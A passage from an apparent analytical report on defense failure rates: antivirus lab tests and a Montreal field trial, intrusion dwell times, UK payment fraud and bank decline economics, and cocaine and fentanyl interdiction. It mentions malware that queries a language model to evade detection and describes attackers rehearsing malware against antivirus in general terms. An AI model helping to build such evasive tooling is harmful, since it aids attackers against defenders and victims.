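Products from different companies can share a weakness because some companies license their detection engine from another. According to the *Malware Protection Test* (2025) from the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's engine, AVG and Norton use Avast's, and F-Secure and TotalAV use Avira's. If those arrangements still held in the spring of 2026, nine of the 20 home products that AV-Comparatives tested that spring used one of these three engines. An attacker who gets past one engine is closer to getting past every brand that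 uses it, although each brand may add its own layers of protection.

### How a laboratory builds a test

In the Malware Protection Test, AV-Comparatives has each product scan malicious files both online and offline. The testers then go online and run any files the product missed, so that its behavior monitoring has a chance to stop them.

The laboratory's other main test imitates web browsing. Testers send a fully updated Windows 11 computer to malicious web addresses and check whether each threat changes the system. According to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), the testers evaluate tens of thousands of addresses a year and discard many, including those that deliver duplicate malware, go offline during the test, or rely on attacks that fail against up-to-date software. About 200 remained for February and March.

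When testers remove duplicates, each distinct threat counts once, however many people encounter it. Suppose 100 kinds of malware are circulating and one accounts for half of all attacks. A product that misses only that one scores 99 percent in the laboratory but fails in half of its customers' encounters. A product that misses only a rare kind also scores 99 percent, but most of its customers never encounter the malware it misses. Vendors usually learn about common malware first, so products probably stop a larger share of customers' encounters than of test samples, at least for attacks aimed at everyone.

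Tests differ between laboratories. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) includes email and web threats that were live at the time, along with targeted attacks that use well-established techniques. AVLab (2026), a Polish laboratory, checks whether a product stops malware on arrival and whether it neutralizes malware that has already started running.

| Test | Threats | Published result |
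|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST, May–June 2026 | 224 new threats | 99.9% on average |
| AV-TEST, May–June 2026 | 11,772 widespread threats found in the previous four weeks | 100% on average |
| AV-Comparatives, February–May 2026 | Live web threats | Seven of 20 products won the top award |
| AVLab, March 2026 | Threats in circulation | At least 99.6% needed for the top certificate |

The threshold comes from AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026). The award count comes from AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), an announcement that gives no percentages. AV-Comparatives also lowers awards for false alarms, so a product without the top award did not necessarily miss more threats than the winners.

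The top scores are so close that the tests can barely rank the products. One miss in 224 lowers a product's score by almost half a percentage point, so an average of 99.9 percent implies that at least two-thirds of the products missed nothing. By the rule of three, a product with a perfect score on 224 threats could still miss as many as 1.3 percent of similar ones. AV-TEST's six-month test of 13 products used more than 800 new threats, which would lower that limit to about 0.4 percent. Six of the 13 received the maximum of 18 points, which also cover speed and ease of use, and four others received 17.7 or 17.8.

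### What turned up on ordinary laptops

The best evidence from everyday use comes from Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues (2013), in *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections*. They modeled it on medical trials, with the antivirus in place of the drug. Between October 2011 and April 2012, 50 people recruited on and around a Montreal campus bought identical Windows 7 laptops at a discount and used them as their own for four months. Participants came to monthly sessions, and those who attended all of them got the full price back. Each laptop ran Trend Micro's premium home product, which reported every detection to the researchers' server. At the sessions, the researchers also ran separate diagnostic tools to look for anything the product had missed.

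The antivirus detected 95 distinct threats on 19 of the 50 participants' laptops (38 percent). Almost all were trojans, which are malware disguised as something harmless. Seventeen threats had arrived on portable storage devices, a route that a test based on web addresses does not cover.

The researchers also found 20 suspicious items that the antivirus had not flagged. After closer analysis, they judged two to be clean, seven unwanted software, nine adware (software that shows advertisements or redirects searches), one definite malware and one probable malware. That left 18 missed threats on 10 laptops. When they rescanned the captured files months after the trial, the antivirus still detected none of them.

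The trial's miss rate depends on which of those items count. If all 18 do, the product missed 18 of 113 threats, or 16 percent, far worse than any laboratory score. If only the definite and probable malware count, it missed two of 97, or about 2 percent. A product that catches 99.5 percent of threats would miss at least two of 97 about one time in twelve, so the narrow count is roughly consistent with the laboratory scores. The antivirus may have ignored the toolbars and adware because its makers didn't classify them as malicious. A customer whose searches now go to an unfamiliar site might still reasonably call that a failure.

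The trial's fifty participants were too few to give a precise rate, and nearly two-thirds of them were students. The trial could also undercount misses, since it would not detect malware that evaded both the antivirus and the diagnostic tools. Many owners would not have reported such malware themselves, since Microsoft's summary of the trial, *Evaluating anti-virus products with field studies*, says that 55 percent of participants with infections didn't notice anything wrong.

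Larger surveys of computers show higher infection rates but have weaker designs. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the security company SurfRight, whose scanner checked about 107,000 computers over 55 days. It found infections on 32 percent of the machines with up-to-date antivirus and 46 percent of the unprotected ones. People often run an extra scanner because they already suspect a problem, so both figures are probably too high for the general population. SurfRight also stood to gain from showing that other companies' products missed malware. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked people instead of scanning their computers, and 31 percent of users reported a virus in 2010. Rates ranged from the low twenties in Germany, Finland and the Netherlands to 40 percent or more in many Eastern European countries. Malware and antivirus have both changed since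 then, so none of these figures is a good estimate for 2026.

### From one encounter to a year

Even a product that performs as well at home as in the laboratory will let some malware through, because people encounter malware repeatedly. If a product catches 99.5 percent of threats and someone encounters n threats in a year, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.995^n.

In the Montreal trial, 50 people encountered 113 threats in four months, counting both detected and missed ones, which puts n at roughly seven per person per year. But one participant had 28 detections, a rate of 84 a year, while most had none.

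| Who | Threats a year | Infection chance at 99.9% | At 99.5% | At 98.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 7 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Most exposed participant | 84 | 8% | 34% | 72% |
| Company with 1,000 average users | 6,800 | 99.9% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

With a 99.5 percent product, the average participant would go about 30 years between infections, but the company would expect 34 infections a year. To have a 95 percent chance of a year without infections, the company would need a product that missed at most about one threat in 130,000. A test on a few hundred threats could not confirm that. The calculation assumes the encounters are independent. If they include many copies of the same malware, the company will have few infections in some years and a great many in others.

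Experts were more likely than other participants to encounter malware. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues classed nine participants as experts because they had set up a home network, made a web page and installed an operating system. About seven of the nine encountered a threat, compared with about 16 of the other 41. The group is small and the result only just reached statistical significance. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, found that heavy network use and peer-to-peer file sharing were also associated with more attacks. Experts may do more things online that expose them to malware.

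### When the user lets it in

Participants had unknowingly installed all the adware that the Montreal researchers found. Antivirus programs have trouble preventing this because most of the software people install is legitimate. If a program warns about every installation, people learn to click past the warnings.

One participant's laptop showed warnings from a fake antivirus called "AV Security Scanner". The program shut down everything except web browsers and asked him to register and enter his payment details. He phoned the researchers instead. By the time he brought the laptop in, the program had apparently removed itself, so the researchers couldn't check whether the real antivirus would eventually have caught it.

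Criminals have since made such tricks a routine way to break into companies. In a technique called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message with instructions to fix the problem by pasting a command into the computer. Visitors who do so run the attacker's code themselves, using a tool built into Windows. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, lists ClickFix among the methods criminals used to get in.

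Other attackers don't need malware at this stage. They phone an IT help desk, pose as an employee and ask for access to that employee's account. When they log in with the real account, antivirus software has no malicious file to find. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, voice phishing like this was the way in for 11 percent of intrusions, while email phishing had fallen to 6 percent. Kutscher attributes the shift to better automated email defenses.

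### Computers without working protection

The laboratories test current versions of each product on updated computers, but many people have older software or no antivirus at all. In SurfRight's study, 27 percent of the computers lacked up-to-date antivirus. At the study's infection rates, a group of 100 such computers would have about 23 infections among the 73 with current antivirus and 12 among the other 27. Computers without current antivirus were more likely to be infected, but about two-thirds of the infected computers had it.

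Missing protection cannot explain the Montreal results, because the researchers managed the antivirus on every laptop. Old software elsewhere on the computer may matter more. AV-Comparatives drops many malicious web addresses from its tests because their exploits no longer work on an updated computer, and it says users can greatly reduce the risk from exploits by updating. A computer two years behind on updates is still vulnerable to many of the attacks the testers discard.

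Some equipment can't run antivirus. Mandiant found spies targeting routers and the virtual private network (VPN) appliances that let employees connect from outside. These devices usually lack the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. An intruder on one of them can read passwords as they cross the network and may never need to touch a computer that antivirus protects.

### Attacks that get a rehearsal

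Anyone can buy antivirus software, including people who write malware. A malware writer can install the leading products on a few computers, run a draft, and change it until none of them detects it. Cloud reputation makes this riskier, because a product with an internet connection may send the draft to its vendor. Testing offline avoids this, but the cloud service may still detect the malware later. Even so, the writer can rule out many forms of detection before attacking anyone. Attackers can test malware against the nine firewalls in Frei's data in the same way.

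Malware that attackers have already tested against an antivirus product can account for most of what the product misses, even if such malware is rare. Suppose a product misses 0.1 percent of ordinary malware but half of the malware that attackers have tested against it, and 2 percent of the threats a customer encounters are of that second kind. The product then misses 1.1 percent of threats overall, eleven times the rate a laboratory would report if its samples contained only ordinary malware.

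Some malware now adapts after it reaches a computer. Kutscher describes two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that try to avoid detection by querying a language model while they run. But he says the vast majority of breaches in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures, not from AI itself.

Laboratories find it hard to include rehearsed attacks because they can test only malware that somebody has already found. Somebody may find malware within hours if it is sent to a million people, but may never find it if it is sent to one. AV-TEST's reports use "zero-day" to mean very new malware, but the laboratory must already have a copy to test it.

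Testers reply that their samples reflect what users encounter. AV-Comparatives says its web test uses exactly the same infection routes a typical user would experience. It also warns that a 100 percent score means only that a product blocked all of the widespread samples in the test. Both statements are fair. Most home users are targets of mass attacks, and the narrow count from the Montreal trial suggests that a good product stops nearly all of these attacks. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues still object to the label "real-world" because the tests involve no human user who could be fooled and the tester's choice of threats may not match what an average person encounters.

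The scores are a much weaker guide to how well a product stops an attacker who has picked one company and is willing to spend weeks on it. SE Labs partly tests this case by including targeted attacks, but where those attacks use well-established techniques, vendors have had the most time to study them.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Some attackers use flaws that the software's maker hasn't yet repaired. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 the first attack on a flaw came, on average, seven days before the patch was released. Exploiting flaws was the most common way in, accounting for 32 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated. A company that installed every patch on the day of its release would still have been exposed to many of these attacks.

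Dwell time is the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. The median in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Espionage cases and cases of North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs each had a median of 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to the number of intruders who had hidden for a long time, often on devices without monitoring. The median can therefore rise partly because investigators have become better at finding old intrusions. The data exclude undiscovered intruders, so the true median could be considerably longer.

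Companies first learned of 52 percent of intrusions from their own staff or systems, up from 43 percent a year earlier, and learned of the rest from someone outside the company.

Ransomware criminals often need much less time than spies. One group gets into a network, then hands its access to another that encrypts or destroys the victim's data. The median time between the first entry and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. An antivirus program that catches the malware a few minutes after it starts may remove the original file but leave the second group connected.

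The intruders who stay hidden longest are also the hardest to learn from. Attackers who plant a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network devices have gone undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, the record of how the attackers got in has been gone for most of a year.

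## How much payment fraud do banks and card networks tolerate?

Payment fraud has better records than most attacks by adaptive adversaries, because customers usually notice a payment they didn't make much sooner than a company notices a hidden intruder, and banks have to account for the missing money. British banks stop only about 70 percent of attempted unauthorized fraud by value, although defenses look almost perfect on the measure the industry uses most, since criminals take only about 6 cents of every $100 that passes through cards. The banks could probably stop more, but beyond a certain point the extra prevention costs them more than the fraud it would stop.

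### Two ways to steal a payment

In unauthorized fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment, for instance with a stolen card number. In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The victim may pay for a car that doesn't exist, or move savings to a "safe account" because a caller claims to be from the bank.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for both kinds, collected from the trade body's members. The last column shows the catch rate by value, not by number of attempts.

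| UK fraud in 2025 | Lost | Prevented | Successful cases | Share stopped, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £594.9m | £1,333.3m | 3,775,687 | 69% |
| Online, phone and mobile banking | £104.4m | £240.2m | 37,646 | 70% |
| Checks | £4.1m | £107.4m | 795 | 96% |
| All unauthorized | £703.4m | £1,680.9m | 3,814,128 | 70% |
| Authorized push payments | £576.4m | Not published | 248,070 | Unknown |

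These are losses that banks know about, and the Crime Survey suggests that victims never report many others.

Authorized fraud has no published catch rate because UK Finance counts prevention only for unauthorized fraud. It is also harder to recognize, because the real customer has logged in with their own phone and password and the bank has to work out that somebody is deceiving them. Bank staff sometimes notice. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. An employee called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them. Calls like this prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, about a tenth of what criminals took through authorized fraud.

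### What a loss rate hides

Card fraud cost banks, merchants and payment processors $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That was 6.43 cents per $100 of the $51.92 trillion in card payments and withdrawals, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The trade publication expects losses to rise 45 percent to $48.5 billion by 2034, but it expects card volume to grow faster, which would lower the rate to about 5.7 cents.

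Card fraud rates differ widely between countries. The United States had 26 percent of card volume in 2024 but 42 percent of the losses, or about 10 cents per $100, compared with 5 cents in the rest of the world. *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* (Evans and McGregor, 2026) reports that Australian losses in the year to June 2025 were A$854 million, or 7.18 cents per $100. The British rate for 2025 was 5.7 pence per £100.

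By that last figure, 99.94 percent of the money spent on British cards went where the cardholder intended. Yet the banks stopped only 69 percent of what criminals tried to take from those cards. Criminals attempted about £1.93 billion of card fraud, only 18 pence for every £100 of spending. If the banks had blocked none of it, and criminals had attempted no more, 99.8 percent of card spending would still have been free of fraud.

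The 69 percent is a share of money, and the share of attempts blocked may be quite different. UK Finance counts a case only when someone loses money, so it does not report how many attempts banks blocked. If the blocked payments averaged about £158, the same as the successful ones, the two shares would be equal. But banks probably look harder at large payments. If the blocked payments were three times as large on average, banks would have stopped only 43 percent of attempts. Repeated tries with the same stolen card could also inflate the 69 percent.

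Between 2016 and 2025, the card fraud loss rate fell by about a third, from 8.4 to 5.7 pence per £100, and the share of attempted card fraud that banks stopped rose from 61 to 69 percent. Over the same years, the number of successful card frauds more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, as criminals adapted by taking smaller sums from many more cards. A bank can reasonably call this progress, but a defender who cares about the number of successful attacks would not.

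### Why a bank lets some thieves through

A bank that wanted to stop all card fraud could decline every payment. Short of that, it has to decide how suspicious a payment must be before it says no. Suppose a payment has a probability q of being fraudulent. If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, it loses L, and if it declines a genuine one, it loses C, which covers the missed fee and the chance that an annoyed customer will switch to another card. Approving the payment costs q × L on average, and declining it costs (1 − q) × C. Declining is cheaper when

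q > C / (L + C)

If a fraudulent payment loses the bank £150 and declining an honest one costs it £3, the bank should decline payments that are more than about 2 percent likely to be fraudulent. Suppose it receives 10,000 payments that each have a 1 percent chance of being fraudulent. Declining them all would stop about 100 fraudulent payments and save £15,000, but it would also block about 9,900 honest ones at a cost of £29,700. The bank does better to approve them all, even though about 100 are probably fraudulent.

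When more money is at stake, a bank should refuse payments at a lower probability of fraud. The average successful check fraud in 2025 cost about £5,200. If a wrong refusal still costs £3, the bank should refuse any check with more than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being fraudulent. This may partly explain why banks stop 96 percent of check fraud by value, though they also have longer to examine a check than a card payment. If a single fraudulent payment did £1 billion of harm, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 330 million, and the bank would have to turn away almost everybody.

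Spending on better detection follows the same logic. If the first £1 million a year prevents £8 million of fraud, the second prevents £2 million and the third prevents £600,000, a profit-seeking bank stops after the second, because it would lose £400,000 on the third.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict real banks are, because UK Finance does not publish how many genuine payments its members wrongly decline.

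L also covers only the bank's own loss. Banks refund nearly all victims of unauthorized fraud, so L is close to the full amount there. Before October 2024, a bank whose customer received the money from a scam generally paid the victim nothing. L was zero for that bank, so under the formula it had no reason to block even a payment it knew was fraudulent, though it still had its legal duties and reputation to consider.

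### Where thieves went after chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds fixed data, which a criminal can copy with a device hidden in a cash machine's card slot and put on a fake card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so an old code is useless. UK Finance says that counterfeit fraud on British cards has fallen since 2008 because the UK introduced chips and other countries gradually followed.

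| Fraud on UK cards | Losses 2016 | Losses 2025 | Cases 2016 | Cases 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | £36.9m | £4.7m | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Remote purchase | £432.3m | £423.5m | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |
| Lost or stolen card | £96.3m | £109.8m | 231,164 | 449,189 |

Remote purchase fraud means buying something online, by phone or by mail with stolen card details. The chip doesn't protect these purchases because the card never touches a reader. Counterfeit losses fell by 87 percent while remote purchase cases more than doubled. This looks like displacement, in which attackers move to another target or method when a defense blocks the first one.

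Displaced card copiers can explain only part of the increase, because counterfeit cases fell by about 90,000 while remote purchase cases rose by 1.76 million. People were also shopping online more, and hackers were stealing card details from retailers in bulk. Remote purchase losses barely changed despite the rise in cases, because the average loss per case dropped from £300 to £132.

The remaining counterfeiters moved, typically using their fake cards in countries that have not yet adopted chips. This is a small-scale example of what Bostrom calls "shopping around." Counterfeit fraud has fallen as more countries have adopted chips, and if every country did, counterfeiters would have nowhere left to use the old method.

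Australian cards are similarly vulnerable abroad. AusPayNet, the industry body where Evans and McGregor work, enforces fraud controls on Australian banks and merchants but can't impose them on foreign merchants. Fraud on Australian cards cost 75 cents per $1,000 spent online at home and $10.75 per $1,000 spent online overseas, about 14 times as much. Overseas merchants received about 3 percent of spending on the cards but accounted for 52 percent of the fraud. Nearly all the fraudulent overseas payments that AusPayNet's members examined lacked strong authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

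That pattern fits criminals choosing the weaker defense, but it doesn't show them moving from one to the other. Domestic online losses fell from A$351 million to A$312 million in a year, while overseas losses stayed about level. At least in that year, the criminals whom Australian controls stopped do not seem to have made up their lost income abroad.

British banks began sending one-time passcodes to confirm online purchases. Criminals responded by persuading customers to read them the codes, then used the codes to make purchases or add the victims' cards to digital wallets. UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss, even though criminals often get around them. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports that remote purchase losses fell 10 percent in the first half of 2026, after campaigns warning customers not to share codes. Over the same period, losses from lost and stolen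 cards rose 10 percent and remote banking losses rose 15 percent.

Card fraud that banks tolerate can also help pay for worse crimes. Evans and McGregor found that advertising services were one of the three main types of merchant where criminals used stolen Australian cards overseas, and they conclude that criminals are using the cards to buy advertisements for scams. When a bank writes off a small card loss, it doesn't count what victims later lose to those scams.

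### Making banks pay for scams

Banks had already made some authorized fraud harder. Before a transfer, a system called Confirmation of Payee tells the customer whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. That helps when a criminal poses as the customer's lawyer and supplies a different account number. It does little when the account is in the name of a fake investment company that the victim believes is real. Scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient made up over half of authorized losses in 2020 but under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim pays the intended recipient, who is a criminal, reached a record £437 million.

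In the UK, refunds for authorized fraud used to depend on the bank. In 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost, compared with 17 percent at firms that had not. In October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for eligible victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, usually, transfers between a customer's own accounts. Firms may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless the customer is vulnerable.

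Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compares the first year under the rule with April to December 2023, before firms began preparing for it. It covers Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers, and dates each scam by when the victim paid. After adjusting for the usual summer peak, Frontier Economics found that scam losses were about 21 percent lower, or £73 million a year. Customers lost £116 of every £1 million they sent, down from £181.

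Firms changed their behavior most where the rule increased their liability most. One firm that had not signed the code told the evaluators that its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls because of the new liability. It then added machine-learning models, delays on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23 percent.

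These cuts suggest that the old failure rates were partly a choice, since firms stopped much more fraud once they had to pay for it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rule applied to every firm at once, which left the evaluators no comparison group, and because firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period tend to move back toward the average in the next. Frontier Economics says the rule drove the fall "at least partially", while the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole estimated fall to it.

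Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on prevention and administration. Their total refunds did not change, because higher refund rates canceled out the fall in fraud. The extra spending therefore saved firms nothing as a group, which helps explain why they had not done this unprompted. Customers gained the £73 million, £39 million through larger refunds and £34 million through avoided losses.

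On those figures the rule produced a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Displacement to international scams, which the rule does not cover, could remove most of it. Losses to those scams rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics did not estimate the cost of delays to genuine payments, which the regulator had earlier put at £6 million to £25 million a year for consumers. But the evaluators think scams would have increased without the rule, which would make its benefit larger.

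Guaranteed refunds could also weaken another defense, the customer's own caution. Frontier Economics found no sign of this, and firms rejected only about 3 percent of claims because the customer had been careless. It may be too early to tell, since only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule.

### Did scams fall or rise?

UK Finance reported that authorized fraud losses rose 19 percent in 2025, the first full calendar year under the rule. Much of the conflict with the evaluation arises because UK Finance assigns each loss to the year when the bank closed the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 therefore concerned payments made before the rule took effect in October 2024.

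| Authorized losses, by date the bank closed the claim | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| All other scams | £351.9m | £325.9m | £354.9m |
| Total | £459.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |

Investment scams account for nearly all of the increase since 2023. Other scams are about level, although the evaluation suggests they should have fallen. However, UK Finance's figures also include business accounts and international payments, and losses on international payments rose from £25.9 million to £69.6 million.

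The evaluation has the opposite weakness of leaving out many investment scams, both before and after the rule. Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so that it could compare the two periods fairly. UK Finance (2026) replied that counting by payment date alone gives an incomplete picture of fraud. The 21 percent fall is therefore weak evidence about investment scams, which now cost victims the most.

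But authorized losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22 percent more than a year earlier, according to The Paypers. Investment scams rose again. Losses also rose 24 percent for purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, and 73 percent for scams that demand a fee or deposit in advance. The evaluators had already seen the number of small scam payments climb in the spring and summer of 2025. Someone who has paid for a nonexistent car or vacation rental usually finds out fairly soon, so late reporting can't explain much of that increase.

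## What share of smuggled drugs is seized?

The interdiction rate is the share of a smuggled drug that officials seize. Any figure for it depends on an estimate of how much got past them, because nobody reports successful shipments, whereas banks learn of most thefts from customers' complaints. For cocaine, the drug with the best figures, the rate was probably around 40 percent in 2024. That is about ten times the catch rate at American airport checkpoints in the 2015 covert tests, yet traffickers probably delivered more cocaine than ever, and it was purer than a decade earlier.

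### Estimating what got past

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates cocaine production by measuring the area of coca in satellite images, then multiplying it by the weight of leaf a hectare yields and the amount of cocaine that laboratories extract from each tonne of leaf. The result, called "potential manufacture", is the amount of pure cocaine that laboratories could have made from the crop. According to UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, farmers grew coca on 385,100 hectares in 2024, enough for about 4,100 tonnes of cocaine (plausible range 3,800 to 4,700 tonnes), or 10.6 kilograms per hectare.

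Satellite images don't show how productive the fields and laboratories are. The area of coca almost tripled between 2014 and 2024 while estimated potential manufacture more than quadrupled, which implies that output per hectare rose by at least a third. If analysts overestimate output per hectare by 25 percent, true manufacture is 20 percent below their estimate and the true interdiction rate is a quarter higher than the calculated one.

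The consumption method divides the amount seized by the sum of the amounts seized and used. It avoids guesses about hidden laboratories, but it depends on surveys of people who have good reason not to answer honestly.

### Cocaine in 2024

Colombia seized about 966 tonnes of cocaine in 2024, roughly 40 percent of the cocaine seized worldwide, according to *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds* (Palacios, 2026). World seizures were therefore about 2,400 tonnes, or 59 percent of the 4,100 tonnes produced. For 2023, ReliefWeb reports 2,275 tonnes seized and 3,708 produced, an interdiction rate of 61 percent.

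Both rates are too high because they divide diluted cocaine by pure cocaine. UNODC's *Cocaine purities* puts the average wholesale purity in 2024 at 68.9 percent, so the 2,400 tonnes contained about 1,650 tonnes of pure cocaine. The table shows the rate at different assumed purities.

| Assumed purity of seized cocaine | Pure cocaine seized | Interdiction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | 2,400 tonnes | 59% |
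| 76% (wholesale, in and near producing countries) | 1,820 tonnes | 44% |
| 68.9% (wholesale, average of reporting countries) | 1,650 tonnes | 40% |
| 59.4% (retail average) | 1,430 tonnes | 35% |

Allowing for the range in production as well, the adjusted rate could be from 30 to 48 percent. The average of 68.9 percent weights every country equally, whether it seized a few kilograms or hundreds of tonnes. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* reports that 64 percent of the weight seized in 2024 was in South America, so 76 percent may be more accurate. However, some countries mix finished powder with cocaine base, a cruder product from an earlier stage of processing.

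Seizure totals are also disputed. The investigative group InSight Crime puts Colombia's 2024 seizures at only 279.7 tonnes, according to Colombia One's *Cocaine Seizures Increase in Colombia, and Venezuela is the Main Route*. InSight Crime warns that authorities measure and report seizures differently. Using its figure instead of UNODC's would cut the world total to about 1,700 tonnes and the seizure rate, at average purity, to 29 percent.

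A quick check against consumption suggests the rate could instead be higher than 40 percent. If traffickers made 4,100 tonnes and lost 1,650, about 2,450 tonnes remained. ReliefWeb reports 25 million users in 2023, so each would have used an average of 98 grams of pure cocaine. That seems a lot, since many users take cocaine only a few times a year. If the true average were 50 grams, users would have taken 1,250 tonnes, and the consumption method would give an interdiction rate of 57 percent.

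The other 1,200 tonnes would then need explaining. Traffickers may be stockpiling cocaine or losing it at sea, surveys may be missing users, or the production estimate may be too high. The discrepancy has grown over time. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* calculates that the amount theoretically available for consumption could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, while the number of users grew more gradually.

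All these rates measure weight, and the share of shipments stopped may be lower. Suppose traffickers send ten loads of four tonnes and sixty loads of one tonne. If officials seize all ten large loads and nothing else, they stop 40 percent of the weight but 14 percent of the shipments.

### American estimates

The U.S. Code requires the Department of Homeland Security to report several drug measures, which use different denominators. At land ports of entry, the department must divide the cocaine it seizes by the estimated total flow. At sea, it must divide the cocaine removed by the flow documented in federal databases, which leaves out undetected boats. For other drugs seized between the land ports, it must compare a year's seizures with the average of the previous five years, so the result can rise simply because more drugs are being smuggled.

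In 2014, General John Kelly, then head of US Southern Command, told Congress that he lacked the ships and aircraft to pursue 74 percent of suspected maritime drug smuggling. Even if every pursuit had succeeded, his forces would have stopped only 26 percent of suspected shipments, and a smaller share of all shipments. By the mid-2020s, the federal government was spending more than $40 billion a year on drug control, with more going to treatment than to interdiction.

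At the land border with Mexico, the interdiction rate for fentanyl can look far too high if it isn't adjusted for purity. The US border agency seized about 27,000 pounds (12 tonnes) of fentanyl in fiscal year 2023, mostly at that border. A federal commission on synthetic opioids estimated in 2022 that three to five tonnes of pure fentanyl would meet a year of American demand for illegal opioids. If consumption was four tonnes, the unadjusted interdiction rate would be 75 percent. But traffickers press fentanyl into pills that are mostly filler. If the seized material averaged 10 percent purity, it contained 1.2 tonnes of pure fentanyl and the rate was 23 percent. The rate would be 13 percent at 5 percent purity and 38 percent at 20 percent purity.

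### Why traffickers can afford to lose so much

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986) sets out economists' standard explanation for how the drug trade survives losses on this scale. Enforcement works like a tax. Traffickers and dealers expect some seizures and prison terms, so they charge enough to make the risks worthwhile. Seizures therefore reduce drug use mainly by raising the price, and the size of the increase depends on what a lost load costs to replace.

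Suppose a trafficker pays $2,000 for a kilogram of cocaine at a South American port, and the same kilogram eventually sells for $100,000 on the street. If officials seize a share s of what he ships, he has to buy 1/(1 − s) kilograms for each one that arrives. The cost of replacing the lost cocaine, per kilogram delivered, is

2,000 × s/(1 − s)

| Share seized on the way | Replacement cost per kilogram delivered | As a share of the street price |
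|---|---|---|
| 10% | $222 | 0.2% |
| 40% | $1,333 | 1.3% |
| 60% | $3,000 | 3% |
| 80% | $8,000 | 8% |
| 95% | $38,000 | 38% |
| 99% | $198,000 | 198% |

Raising the seizure rate from 40 to 60 percent would be extraordinary for any customs service, but it would add less than 2 percent to the street price. Seizures alone start to threaten the business only at rates above 90 percent. The table leaves out the costs of boats, fuel and wages for crews who risk prison, which would make each loss more expensive. If they added $3,000 per kilogram shipped, the figures in the last two columns would be two and a half times as large.

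Where drugs are seized matters for the same reason. UNODC reports that South America's share of the cocaine seized worldwide rose from 40 percent in 1998 to 64 percent in 2024, as governments tried harder to stop cocaine before it left the region. Loads seized there tend to be large and undivided, which adds to the tonnage, but they are also the cheapest to replace. If a kilogram is worth $2,000 at a South American port and $25,000 wholesale in Europe, traffickers lose $20 million when ten tonnes are seized at the port and $25 million when one tonne is seized in Europe.

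Economists disagree about how much a rise in the import price raises the street price. If dealers add a fixed dollar amount to what they pay, a $1,000 rise in a $25,000 import price adds $1,000 to the $100,000 street price, or 1 percent. If they add a percentage, the street price rises by 4 percent, the same as the import price. Even 4 percent is a modest effect for a large increase in seizures.

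The account also means that seizing a tonne of cocaine reduces consumption by less than a tonne. At a 40 percent seizure rate, producers must make 1.67 kilograms for every kilogram they want to deliver, so part of the world's coca crop is grown only to replace what officials seize.

### Prices, purity and use

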